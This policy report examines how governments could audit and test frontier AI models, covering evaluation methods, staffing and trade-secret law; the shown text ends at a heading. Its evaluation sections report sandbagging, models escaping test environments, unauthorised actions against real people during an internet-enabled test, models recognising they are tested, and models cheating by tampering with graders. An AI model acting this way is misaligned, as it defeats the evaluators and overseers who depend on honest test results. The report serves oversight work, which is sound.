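After Enron, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, made committees of independent directors responsible for hiring them, and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which was running within about a year. The PCAOB inspects audit firms and can punish them, and gets most of its money from fees on listed companies. In 2023 its inspectors found that about 46% of the audits they examined lacked enough evidence for the auditor's opinion. Inspectors look for riskier audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. Two decades of supervision have not made auditing reliable, but the inspections have exposed failures that hardly anyone would otherwise know about.

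Brundage and colleagues borrow several of these ideas. They would require auditors to disclose their financial ties, impose waiting periods on people who move between auditing and the industry, and standardise contracts so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* already includes protocols for disclosing conflicts and for "cool off periods", and METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and to be open about limits on access. METR's team at Anthropic keeps its work separate from that of METR colleagues who collaborate with the company on other projects. A company can withdraw these protections when it next negotiates an agreement, so they would be stronger in a statute.

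The most thorough remedy would be to stop developers from choosing and paying their own auditors. A public body could instead assign each developer an accredited auditor and pay the auditors from a common fund. The US Senate voted for a similar system for some credit ratings in 2010, but the final law only ordered a study, and regulators never adopted the system. It might be easier to introduce for frontier AI, which has only a handful of developers and no established audit firms to object. Illinois already charges large developers fees to cover the cost of administering its law, and could collect the auditors' pay the same way. The state would need officials who could judge which auditors are competent, and it would have to prevent politicians from giving the work to their friends.

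## What it takes to design and run evaluations at the frontier

Officials who accredit auditors, refuse a release or check a developer's paperwork have to tell a good test from a bad one, and they will struggle if nobody in government has ever run one. An evaluation has about nine steps. A government can do some of them alone but needs the developer's help with others.

| Step | Skill | Computing power | Access needed |
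|---|---|---|---|
| Define the harm | Specialists in weapons, biology or cybercrime | None | None |
| Build tasks that stand for it | The same specialists and software engineers | Little | None, since evaluators can try the tasks on released models |
| Keep answers out of training data | Data analysts | Little | Composition data and the list of reinforcement learning tasks |
| Find out how well people do | Professionals or amateurs to attempt the tasks | None | None |
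| Draw out the model's best performance | Machine-learning engineers | A great deal | Black-box with safeguards off, or grey-box for further training |
| Contain the test | Security engineers | Servers for a simulated network | None beyond the model under test |
| Score the attempts | Specialists and statisticians | Moderate, if AI helps with marking | Full transcripts, ideally with the model's reasoning |
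| Estimate the uncertainty | Statisticians | A great deal, for repeated attempts | More time at the same level |
| Report | Specialists and lawyers | None | The exact version and settings |

### Turning a harm into tasks

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* lists the harms that developers usually test for, including help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and some kinds of autonomous behaviour. "Cyberattack" is too vague to test, so evaluators have to choose a narrower question, such as whether a model working alone can take over a company's network.

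The cheapest cyber tasks are "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text. No model could solve the expert-level puzzles of the AI Security Institute (AISI) before April 2025. A year later, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time. But each puzzle tests one skill, while a real attacker has to combine dozens of steps across several machines. AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to attack, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network.

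Biology is harder to simulate. Evaluators can't ask an amateur to make a real pathogen with L5's help, so they use written questions or harmless laboratory work that requires similar skills. Larkfield could then argue that success on these substitutes proves little about whether L5 could help an amateur make a pathogen.

A badly chosen measure can also reward the wrong behaviour. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* summarises advice on this that Anthropic published in November 2026. A model that refuses every question about suicide would do well on a test that counts refusals, but would fail people in a crisis. Even the order of the answers in a multiple-choice test can change a score. Anthropic recommends that measurement specialists design tests together with people who know the subject. That takes time, and the AI Security Institute reported in 2024 that its first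 sets of tests had taken "thousands of hours" to build.

Evaluators then have to keep the answers out of training data. AISI decided early on to keep its detailed methods and results confidential so that nobody could manipulate the tests, according to techUK (2024). It has since published much more, but any institute has to keep some questions secret.

A regulator would struggle to keep the tasks secret in court. If it refused to let Larkfield release L5 and Larkfield sued, Larkfield would ask to see the tasks L5 had completed, and if it got them, it could train its next model on them. The court might let only independent experts see the tasks. Otherwise the regulator would need a new set after every lawsuit.

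### How long the task takes a person

A score is easier to interpret when evaluators know how well people do on the same task. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the network attack. To measure this, it would have to time several professionals who didn't know the route as they attacked the network.

The best-known measure from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, is a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few long tasks.

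Long tasks are scarce partly because people have to do them too. A 270-hour task is almost seven weeks' work for one person. An institute that wanted three people to attempt each of 20 such tasks would need 60 specialists who could each spare seven weeks. Their results might not stay useful for long. The AI Security Institute says the length of the tasks that models can complete in its own narrow set of cyber tests has been doubling every few months.

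### Drawing out the model's best performance

Evaluators have to limit how much computing power a model can use on each attempt, and the limit affects the result. For its capture-the-flag puzzles, AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt and averaged the results of five attempts. It later showed that a higher limit changes a model's measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve and how fast the frontier seems to advance. An evaluator with little money may therefore miss a danger that a well-funded criminal would find.

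At $10 per million tokens, testing one model on 100 tasks, with five attempts per task and 50 million tokens per attempt, would cost $250,000. Testing thirty models would cost $7.5 million, three-quarters of CAISSI's reported annual budget. Free computing credits from developers, like those METR received, can cover the cost, but they let the company being tested help decide how thorough the test can be.

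Evaluators also need a version of the model that will carry out the test tasks, as they did with L5. Developers equip the models they sell with classifiers, filters that detect and block dangerous requests. If these are left on during a test, the results mainly measure the filters. AISI can switch off the cyber classifiers because developers treat it as a trusted partner, a status ordinary customers cannot get.

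A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI has tried ten methods of detecting this in an "auditing game", in which one team prepares models that hide their abilities and another tries to identify them. Until such methods are reliable, a low score is weaker evidence than a high one. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) makes the general point that a completed task conclusively shows that the model can do at least that much. If the model fails, it may still be able to do the task under other conditions.

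### Keeping the test contained

A model that can attack networks needs a test environment from which it can't reach real ones. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed escapes in the summer of 2026. In a separate incident at the AI Security Institute (AISI), evaluators had deliberately allowed internet access, and the models took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 attempts, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). AISI found no resulting harm.

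AISI's staff noticed the problem through general security monitoring, because they had no system for watching the evaluation as it ran. They had also misconfigured some of the instructions, so the model wrongly inferred that it had to exceed its limits to solve the task. AISI has strong technical staff, so a less experienced regulator could easily make the same mistakes.

Cutting off internet access is the obvious remedy, but it makes the test less realistic. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, from Irregular, a private company that runs cyber evaluations, argues that internet access is sometimes essential because real attackers use it. The AI Security Institute (AISI) now requires evaluators to justify internet access each time, restricts it more finely and has introduced live monitoring. It stopped its highest-risk cyber tests while it made these changes. AISI resumed most of its evaluation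 work around the start of October, about two months after discovering the incident, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

A two-month pause is a nuisance for a research institute, but an agency with six weeks to approve or refuse each model would have had to decide without its most important cyber results. An agency that compelled Larkfield to hand over L5 would probably also be responsible for any damage L5 did during the test. It would therefore need good security engineers before it started testing, and rules on who could stop a test at night or on a weekend.

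Isolation creates a further problem, because a model may recognise an artificial environment and behave better than it would elsewhere. AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in an isolated environment on its research platform and asked what it could learn. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. An agent that knows it is inside a testing institute can presumably infer that it is being tested.

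Models can also mistake real systems for a simulation, which is dangerous. Irregular reports that this happened in most of the cases it found. AISI couldn't determine exactly when the model in its own incident understood that its actions were real. Evaluators with white-box access can search a model's internal states for signs that it has recognised a test, but they need the developer's permission to do this if the model is closed.

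### Scoring a model that cheats

The network attack is scored on whether the model takes control of the network, but a model may pass in a way the designers didn't intend, for example by looking up a published solution or tampering with the program that marks the result. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in every one of its cyber evaluations.

How an evaluator scores cheating can affect the result more than anything else. METR gave three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. Counting cheating as success rather than failure raises the figure. The highest value is about 24 times the lowest. METR distrusts its measurements above 16 hours, and two of the three values are well above that. If a law required approval for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, whether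 GPT-5.6 Sol needed approval would depend on how cheating was scored.

How evaluators should treat a cheat depends on how the model cheated. If L5 found the answer in a file the evaluators had left accessible, the attempt would show little about its ability to attack a network. But breaking into the marking program through a real security flaw would demonstrate the kind of skill the evaluators were worried about. Somebody has to read the transcript to find out which happened, and long attacks produce very long transcripts. AISI has released Transect, an open-source tool that helps evaluators follow what an agent did and choose which parts to investigate. Other AI models can do some of the marking, but Anthropic recommends checking their marks against those of human experts.

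Faulty tests can also make models look worse than they are. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming problems, grades a model's solution by running tests on its code. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59% of these, or at least about 16% of the whole set, had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, which would have raised their scores. The two errors don't cancel out, because they affect different problems and models.

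Programmers checked the problems in SWE-bench Verified before its release, but the faults still went unnoticed for a long time. Before using even a popular benchmark to support a legal decision, a public body would have to check that the benchmark is sound enough, preferably by asking people who didn't build it to solve a sample of the problems.

### Three successes in ten attempts

The Decoder reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's network attack from start to finish. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version succeeded in 6 of 10. Ten attempts per version are too few to show that the underlying success rate doubled.

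The Wilson interval gives a range of true success rates that are reasonably consistent with a result. If a model succeeds in a share *p* of *n* attempts, the two ends of the interval are:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For a 95% interval, *z* is 1.96. Three successes in ten give a range of about 11% to 60%, and six in ten give about 31% to 83%, so the ranges overlap widely. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about 37% of the time, according to a standard exact test.

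These numbers matter to a regulator who has to defend a refusal in court. Neither result would be enough under a law that let the regulator block models that could take over such a network "more often than not", because both ranges include rates below 50%. If the law instead covered any model "able to" take over the network, a single verified success would be enough. This second wording also fits the danger better, because criminals can try again. Even at a true success rate of 11%, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have about a two-in-three chance of succeeding at least once.

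Approving a model on ten attempts is risky too. If it failed all ten, the 95% interval for its success rate would still run from zero to about 28%. More attempts would help, but even 100, which would take ten times the computing power, would leave a range of 22% to 40% if the model succeeded 30 times. AISI has released a tool called optstop that stops a test once the estimate is precise or stable enough. The money this saves on easy cases can be spent on doubtful ones.

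The intervals also cover only chance variation between repeated attempts on one simulated network. A developer's lawyers would probably spend more time on how little that network resembled their customers' systems. AISI "cannot say for sure" whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. AISI plans to build simulated networks with detection software and a real-time response to attacks. Until it does, a regulator would be safer relying on AISI's narrower finding that the model can exploit systems with weak security. The regulator could then argue that many organisations have such systems.

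The final report has to give enough detail for somebody else to repeat the test. It should state which version of the model the evaluators tested, which safeguards they switched off, what tools and token limit they used, and how they treated cheating. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that evaluators should also keep a record of each test's configuration and who approved it. Then, if they discover months later that they set up a test environment wrongly, they can work out which results to withdraw. A regulator could then have to reopen an approval or a refusal.

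### What public institutes can do without the developer

AISI has shown that a public body can carry out a demanding cyber evaluation from start to finish. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before their release. AISI and CAISI also jointly tested the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models.

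Other governments can build on existing software and guidance. The AI Security Institute (AISI) spent two years building its testing software and has published much of it in an Engineering Playbook, which it says other organisations can use as a design for "building their own AISI". Public institutes from ten jurisdictions, including Kenya, Singapore and the EU, completed their first joint guidance on good evaluation practice in July, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). These resources will save a new institute a lot of engineering, but the institute will still need people who can design a virology test or notice that a model has cheated.

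An institute with these people can evaluate open-weight models almost entirely by itself. It can download the model, remove the safeguards, train it further and examine its internal states without asking anyone. It would still lack the training information, so it might not know whether the test was in the training data, and it would have no access to the model before its public release.

Developers of closed models control nearly all of the access in the table, and AISI cannot demand any of it. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release but had no access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. By October, AISI was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Asked about this access, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the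 permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) may soon need access to more than developers' finished models. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, AISI argues that rapid progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk and oversee frontier systems. Risks now appear earlier, while developers are still building a model. AISI's priority is to work with developers on new technical practices and controls for this stage, which could later inform formal standards. It says it does not want to impose requirements. To test for risks that early, evaluators would need access to checkpoints and to the systems in which the developer uses its own models.

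A blind trial would give better evidence of whether public evaluators are good enough. A developer could prepare 20 models and secretly train half of them to have, and hide, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous ability. AISI, a private evaluator and another company's internal team would each get the same time, computing power and access. They would report which models had the hidden ability, and the organisers would count the misses and false alarms. Repeating the trial with black-box, grey-box and white-box access would show how much each extra level of access helps. If AISI did as well as the company's team, it would be hard to argue that governments lack the skill for this work. If every team did badly without white-box access, a regulator would gain more from a legal right to that access than from hiring more testers.

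## Staff, pay and budgets

According to Mint's *AI oversight*, a September 2026 opinion article, AISI is the world's best-funded agency for testing advanced AI and has a little over 100 technical staff. The other public bodies have fewer people for similar work.

| | Total staff | Technical staff on frontier models | Yearly budget | Top pay | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | About 250 (August 2025) | Over 100 technical staff in all (2025–26) | £66 million (2026) | £145,000 | Permanent, in an advert from December 2025 |
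| CAISSI | No more than about 80 (estimate, July 2026) | Unclear | $10 million (fiscal 2026) | Unclear | Unclear |
| EU AI Office | About 140 to 145 (June to August 2026) | Most of the 36 to 40 people in its safety unit (summer 2026) | €46.5 million, period unclear (2025) | About $120,000 (2025) | One year, renewable up to six (posts for 2027) |
| AVERI (private) | 14 planned (2026) | Unclear | $13 million sought, period unclear (2026) | Unclear | Unclear |

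The British figures are the most reliable. DSIT, the ministry that houses the AI Security Institute (AISI), confirms the number of technical staff in its annual report for 2025–26. Some of these staff study safeguards, alignment or the effects of AI on society rather than testing models. AISI also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing, so it has more resources than its budget shows.

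CAISSI has received $10 million in each of the last three fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. At $1.35 to the pound, AISI gets almost nine times as much. AP reports a ratio of eight, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports almost six. The Transformer article also reports that AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISSI. If AISI still employs about 250 people, CAISSI has no more than about 80. A staff of 80 would use up the whole budget at $125,000 per person, and CAISSI also has to buy computing time, so it probably has fewer people than that.

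CAISSI is small but has a strong technical reputation in Washington, and its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led alignment work at OpenAI. But Transformer reports that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISSI. CAISSI may have found flaws that the companies did not publish, though its size is probably part of the explanation.

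AVERI, a nonprofit founded by Miles Brundage, campaigns for independent audits. It had raised $7.5 million and wanted $13 million to cover its 14 staff, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. The $13 million is about $930,000 a person, though it may have to last several years. METR, which runs evaluations itself, has attracted far more money.

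### How many people the AI Office has

Published staff figures for the AI Office range from 36 to 145, mostly because they count different groups. In June 2026 Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that the office employed more than 140 people, over 40 of them in the safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*). In August a Commission official put the total at about 145 (Dagens PS, *EU blir världens AI-polis*).

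The safety unit, one of six, supervises the most advanced models. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts its staff at 36, and tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama* puts it at 37. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit have 71 people together. So the compliance unit has about 35, and roughly 70 people work elsewhere in the office. Virkkunen's figure for the safety unit is slightly higher, possibly because a few people left or because temporary staff were counted differently.

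In October AFP reported in The New Indian Express that the office had around 125 staff, which would mean it had lost about 20 people in two months. That figure is probably out of date, because Transformer had given almost the same number a year earlier. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported in July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. This probably isn't a separate intake, because the number is very close to both the size of the existing safety unit and the number of posts planned for 2027.

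The EU's AI Office has only recently reached the size that the Commission announced in May 2024 (Law Society of Ireland, *EU's AI office to employ more than 140*). In autumn 2025 it planned to recruit another 35 people by the end of the year, but by the following June it had grown by only about 15. Its work has also grown, and *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that it wanted 53 more people to centralise enforcement and run a regulatory sandbox, a supervised scheme for trying out new products.

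In its next intake, the European Commission's AI Office plans to fill about 40 contract posts during 2027, shared between its safety and compliance units. Some will go to lawyers, paralegals and operations staff, so the office will gain fewer than 40 technical specialists. *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) also says the Commission may postpone or stop the recruitment, depending on the 2027 budget.

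### Pay

Technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million a year, Transformer reports. Ten people paid that much would use up CAISI's entire budget. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told Congress in July that testing experts are especially hard to recruit because they could easily earn more in the private sector.

AISI uses a "technical talent allowance" to pay more than normal civil service salaries. Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher* advert offers between £65,000 and £145,000. At the top level, the allowance (£76,230) is larger than the base salary (£68,770). The Commission has no such flexibility. In autumn 2025, AI Office postings offered between $55,000 and $120,000, which András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, blamed on rigid pay scales.

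The pay gap between AISI and the AI Office narrows after tax, because EU staff pay little tax. In England a salary of £145,000 leaves about £89,000 (about $120,000) after income tax and national insurance. A senior specialist would therefore take home only somewhat more at AISI than at the AI Office, and far less at either than at OpenAI. Both institutions have to find people who will accept a large pay cut, perhaps out of public spirit or for the chance to study unreleased models.

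### Contracts, nationality and clearance

The contracts differ more than the pay. The Commission's new posts start with a one-year contract, which it can extend to six years in total. A researcher would have to give up a secure job and perhaps move to Brussels for a post that might last a year, and the Commission would lose its most experienced recruits after six years. The AI Security Institute offered a permanent contract, with pay of £115,000, for its post of *Research Scientist, Open Source Technical Safeguards*.

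Hiring at the Commission is also slow. Applicants fill in a form for this call, register separately in the EU's recruitment database, and may then have to pass a computer-based multiple-choice test and an interview. Passing the test doesn't guarantee a job. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that some candidates had taken other jobs while they waited.

Nationality and language rules shrink the pool of candidates further. The Commission requires EU citizenship and a satisfactory knowledge of a second EU language, and it faces informal pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a think tank, said that few Europeans have the necessary expertise and that many who do leave for the United States or choose cities such as London and Paris over Brussels.

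The AI Office could not hire a Canadian engineer who knows how to remove a model's refusal training. The AI Security Institute (AISI) could, and would sponsor her visa, but some of its jobs require security vetting. Security Clearance usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and Developed Vetting, the highest level, usually requires ten. According to IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist*, an AISI advert for chemical and biological work, Developed Vetting is "largely restricted to UK nationals". AISI's openness to foreign applicants therefore helps it least with the kind of biology tests that L5 needs.

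### Recruits from the companies under supervision

Many of the best-qualified recruits come from the companies they would supervise. Simon Möller joined the AI Office's safety unit from Google, and AISI's Jade Leung and Geoffrey Irving also came from developers. Such recruits know where a developer is likely to have cut corners, but they may also own shares in their former employer or hope to return to it.

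An agency can make recruits sell their shares, keep them off their former employer's models for a year or two, and make them wait after leaving before they join a developer. The Commission's new posts are subject to conflict-of-interest rules. Such rules are reasonable, but they limit the use of scarce expertise. If a former Larkfield engineer joined the safety unit and could not work on L5, the unit would have to work on it without the one member who knew how Larkfield builds its models. A waiting period would be especially hard on someone with a one-year contract, who might be unable to work in the field once their pay stopped.

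Barring such people altogether would be worse. The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025. In January 2026 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, an EU official with a doctorate in neuroscience and a long career in telecoms policy and funding, but no direct experience in AI safety, according to tportal. He has few industry ties that could compromise him, but he depends on his staff to judge whether an evaluation is any good.

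### How many people the EU would need

The think tank Pour Demain found the office's planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models, according to Christoph. Christoph doesn't explain how Pour Demain arrived at 160. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a brief item on a small Czech website, reports that eight think tanks have asked for the same number in an open letter. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, had earlier called for at least 200 people in the safety and compliance units alone. The supporters of these similar numbers may have influenced one another, so their agreement is weak evidence that any of the numbers is right.

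The safety unit alone would have to more than quadruple to reach 160 people. If the compliance unit counts as well, the office starts from 71 and would have about 111 people by the end of 2027, still about 49 short, provided it fills every new post and nobody leaves.

The right number of staff depends mainly on how much testing the office does itself. Testing 30 models a year for six weeks each would take about six teams if developers are not to wait long. With eight people per team, that makes 48 evaluators and leaves 112 of the 160 staff for legal work, security, incident reports and correspondence with dozens of companies, which seems plausible. If the office instead tested five models a year and otherwise checked developers' own reports, one team could do the testing, and the office might need fewer than 160 people.

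The office's safety unit has 36 people, too few to cover every risk. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, warned in Dagens PS against putting every resource into cybersecurity and loss of control just because those risks are in the news. Her concern is fair, since the Act also covers threats to fundamental rights. But dangerous cyber abilities have already led to break-ins, so it is defensible for such a small unit to put cybersecurity first.

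### Capacity in 24 countries

Shortages also exist outside Brussels and Washington. The World Internet Conference assessed how prepared 24 countries were to govern frontier AI, using public evidence up to 31 August 2026. Its researchers checked 130 yes-or-no facts about each country, such as whether it had a dedicated budget for AI governance, and used them to place the country in one of five tiers on each of 22 indicators. They treated the top two tiers as "relatively stable arrangements". Only seven countries reached those tiers for organisation and resources, compared with 16 for setting standards.

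The indicator for organisation and resources is a poor guide to how many countries can test a model. A country can reach the second tier with one dedicated post, a training scheme for civil servants, and binding rules on the government's own use of AI. Without those rules, it would miss the tier even if it had a hundred expert testers.

The indicator for adversarial testing is more relevant, and fewer than 40% of the countries reached its top two tiers. However, it counts results published by any domestic institution, and the researchers drew on companies' own safety reports. OpenAI's work could therefore raise the American rating even if CAISI had no staff.

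The researchers recorded a "no" when they found no public evidence, so a government that tests in secret looks unprepared. They also chose countries partly for how much information was available, and 13 of the 24 are high-income, so the average country is probably less prepared than the sample. They did not combine the ratings into country scores or rankings. The clearest result is that 51% of the ratings for laws and institutions were in the top two tiers, compared with 34% for technical safety and evaluation. Governments seem to have found it easier to write rules than to build the teams to check compliance.

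### Contractors, secondments and AI tools

An agency that can't hire enough people could pay outside experts for each evaluation. This works well for a narrow task, such as writing virology questions, and the AI Office can already consult its scientific panel. But Christoph considers independent evaluators who could assess a frontier model even scarcer than the safety unit's staff. Developers hire the same few organisations, so contractors would often have a conflict of interest. Public agencies can also help one another. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, supports the Commission department that contains the AI Office, according to Pisonero Hernández.

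Secondments would bring in people with recent experience of training models. FedScoop reported that Kratsios told Congress CAISI should be able to recruit talented people for "tours of duty". Lower pay is easier to accept for a year or two than permanently, and people who return to industry may take a better understanding of public testing with them. The agency would still need permanent staff to keep the confidential files and defend old decisions. If Larkfield challenged a test of L5 in court two years later, the engineer who ran the test might by then be working for Larkfield.

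AI tools can save a lot of reading. If L5 attempted 100 tasks five times each, a specialist spending half an hour on each of the 500 transcripts would need 250 hours, or more than six weeks, to check them all for cheating. If an AI tool flagged 100 as suspicious, the specialist could read those and a random 50 of the rest in 75 hours. But even if none of those 50 contained cheating, up to about 20 of the 350 unread transcripts still might, at the usual 95% confidence level. A regulator could accept that uncertainty in a routine check, but probably not in a decision to keep L5 off the market.

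The tools also need supervision. Investigators of the Hugging Face break-in found that their AI agents made confident mistakes. The most capable models for this work come from the companies that the agency supervises, so the AI Office would have to let one developer's model help judge a rival's, or use an open-weight model that might be worse at detecting clever cheating.

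## How well regulators have kept industrial secrets

If the AI Office demands Larkfield's filter logs and data mixture, Larkfield has to trust officials not to reveal them to its rivals. Some of those officials may hope to work for a rival next. Regulators of drugs, chemicals, banks and nuclear plants have held similar secrets for decades.

### What the law promises

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only the data they need, must secure it against cyberattacks and must delete it when they no longer need it. The protection of trade secrets has an exception where EU trade-secrets law permits disclosure, for example when a whistleblower reveals wrongdoing in the public interest. The EU treaties also bind officials to secrecy after they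 leave their posts. A company can claim damages if an EU institution unlawfully harms it, but Larkfield would struggle to prove how much a leaked mixture had cost it.

In the United States, the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal official to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. Offenders lose their jobs and can go to prison for up to a year. The Act doesn't cover state officials, and a company cannot sue under it, though it can ask a court to stop an agency from releasing a file. Freedom-of-information law also exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information from disclosure. In 2019 the Supreme Court broadened this exemption to cover information that its owner keeps private and gives to the government under an assurance of privacy, even without proof that disclosure would do serious competitive harm.

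The exemption doesn't allow an agency to withhold files from Congress. It also does little to protect Larkfield from an author who has already sued over copyright, because the author can demand the data list directly from Larkfield. The regulator's copy would matter more to authors who are still deciding whether to sue.

A government that uses a company's secrets may have to pay for them. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) concerned test data that Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to get its pesticides registered. The law let the agency use one company's data to assess a rival's product and publish some of that data. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution, which requires the government to pay for property it takes. Whether Monsanto had a claim depended on when it submitted the data. From October 1972 to September 1978, the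 statute promised confidentiality for data that companies marked as trade secrets, so breaking that promise could be a taking. Monsanto had no such promise for earlier data, and it knew the terms when it submitted later data.

A developer's rights would therefore depend largely on what the law promised when the developer handed over its files. H.R. 9363, the bill to put CAISSI into law, would promise that no government could use a developer's information to regulate its related activities. If a later Congress let a regulator use files submitted under that promise, developers could argue that they were owed compensation. Clear terms from the start would reduce this problem but might not eliminate it. In a 2015 case about raisins, the Supreme Court held that permission to sell ordinary produce is not a special benefit that the government can trade for property. A developer would argue that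 permission to sell a chatbot is not a special benefit either, unlike permission to sell a pesticide.

### California's training-data law in court

California's AB 2013 requires developers to post a general description of their training data, covering 12 topics. Elon Musk's AI company xAI (now called SpaceXAI) sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* quotes the company calling AB 2013 a "trade secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The company argues that the law takes its property, compels it to speak and is too vague.

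In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training data law while xAI's case against it continued (Brittain, *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026). He accepted that xAI could bring the case, because California had not ruled out enforcing the law against it (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*). He also accepted that details of datasets could "hypothetically" be trade secrets, but found that xAI had described its own too abstractly to show a likely taking (Chambers, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026). A company that identified a specific secret, perhaps in a sealed filing, might do better.

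In *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026) compare the description AB 2013 requires to an ingredient label and note that the law doesn't demand code, weights or trade secrets. Rashkovich works for a group that filed a brief against xAI. The comparison doesn't entirely help California, because in 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish tobacco companies' ingredients for each brand. AB 2013 requires much less detail. LawAI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have posted their summaries, so they presumably found a way to comply without revealing much.

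xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision by 28 November, reports Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*.

xAI's property argument would be weaker against a regulator that keeps its files confidential, because publication destroys a trade secret and a confidential filing doesn't. The free-speech argument could have wider effects. Bernal applied an intermediate test, California wants a more lenient one, and xAI wants "strict scrutiny", which few disclosure laws would survive. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI could threaten California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois'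 SB 315. It is less clear whether such a ruling would also reach confidential reports to an agency.

### Chemical, nuclear and drug secrets

American chemical makers have filed secrets with the EPA since the 1970s. Before making a new substance, a company reports its identity, expected volume and production process, and can claim much of this as confidential. The public may then see only a generic name. Safety studies get less protection, but when the EPA releases one, it must withhold the proportions of a confidential mixture. An AI regulator could likewise publish L5's test results but keep secret how much of its training data came from each source.

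Companies have made too many secrecy claims under this system. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2005 that about 95% of notices for new chemicals included one, probably because claims were so easy to make. Since 2016 companies have had to justify most claims when they file, and claims generally expire after ten years unless renewed. The EPA must review claims about a chemical's identity and at least a quarter of the others. Without similar rules, Larkfield's lawyers would probably mark every page confidential, and officials would spend their time protecting trivial material.

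The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, handles secrets that matter to both companies and armies. Its standard agreement limits it to the minimum information it needs. A country can also ask inspectors to read particularly sensitive design information on site, so the agency never takes a copy away. Countries can reject individual inspectors, and the IAEA's statute forbids staff from disclosing industrial secrets.

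The agency has less control over what it sends to others. Its restricted reports on Iran go to member states, and journalists routinely obtain them. The AI Office faces a similar risk because it has to consult a board of 27 member states before it evaluates a model. The Office could tell the board why it wants to test L5 without circulating the filter logs.

#### Drug master files

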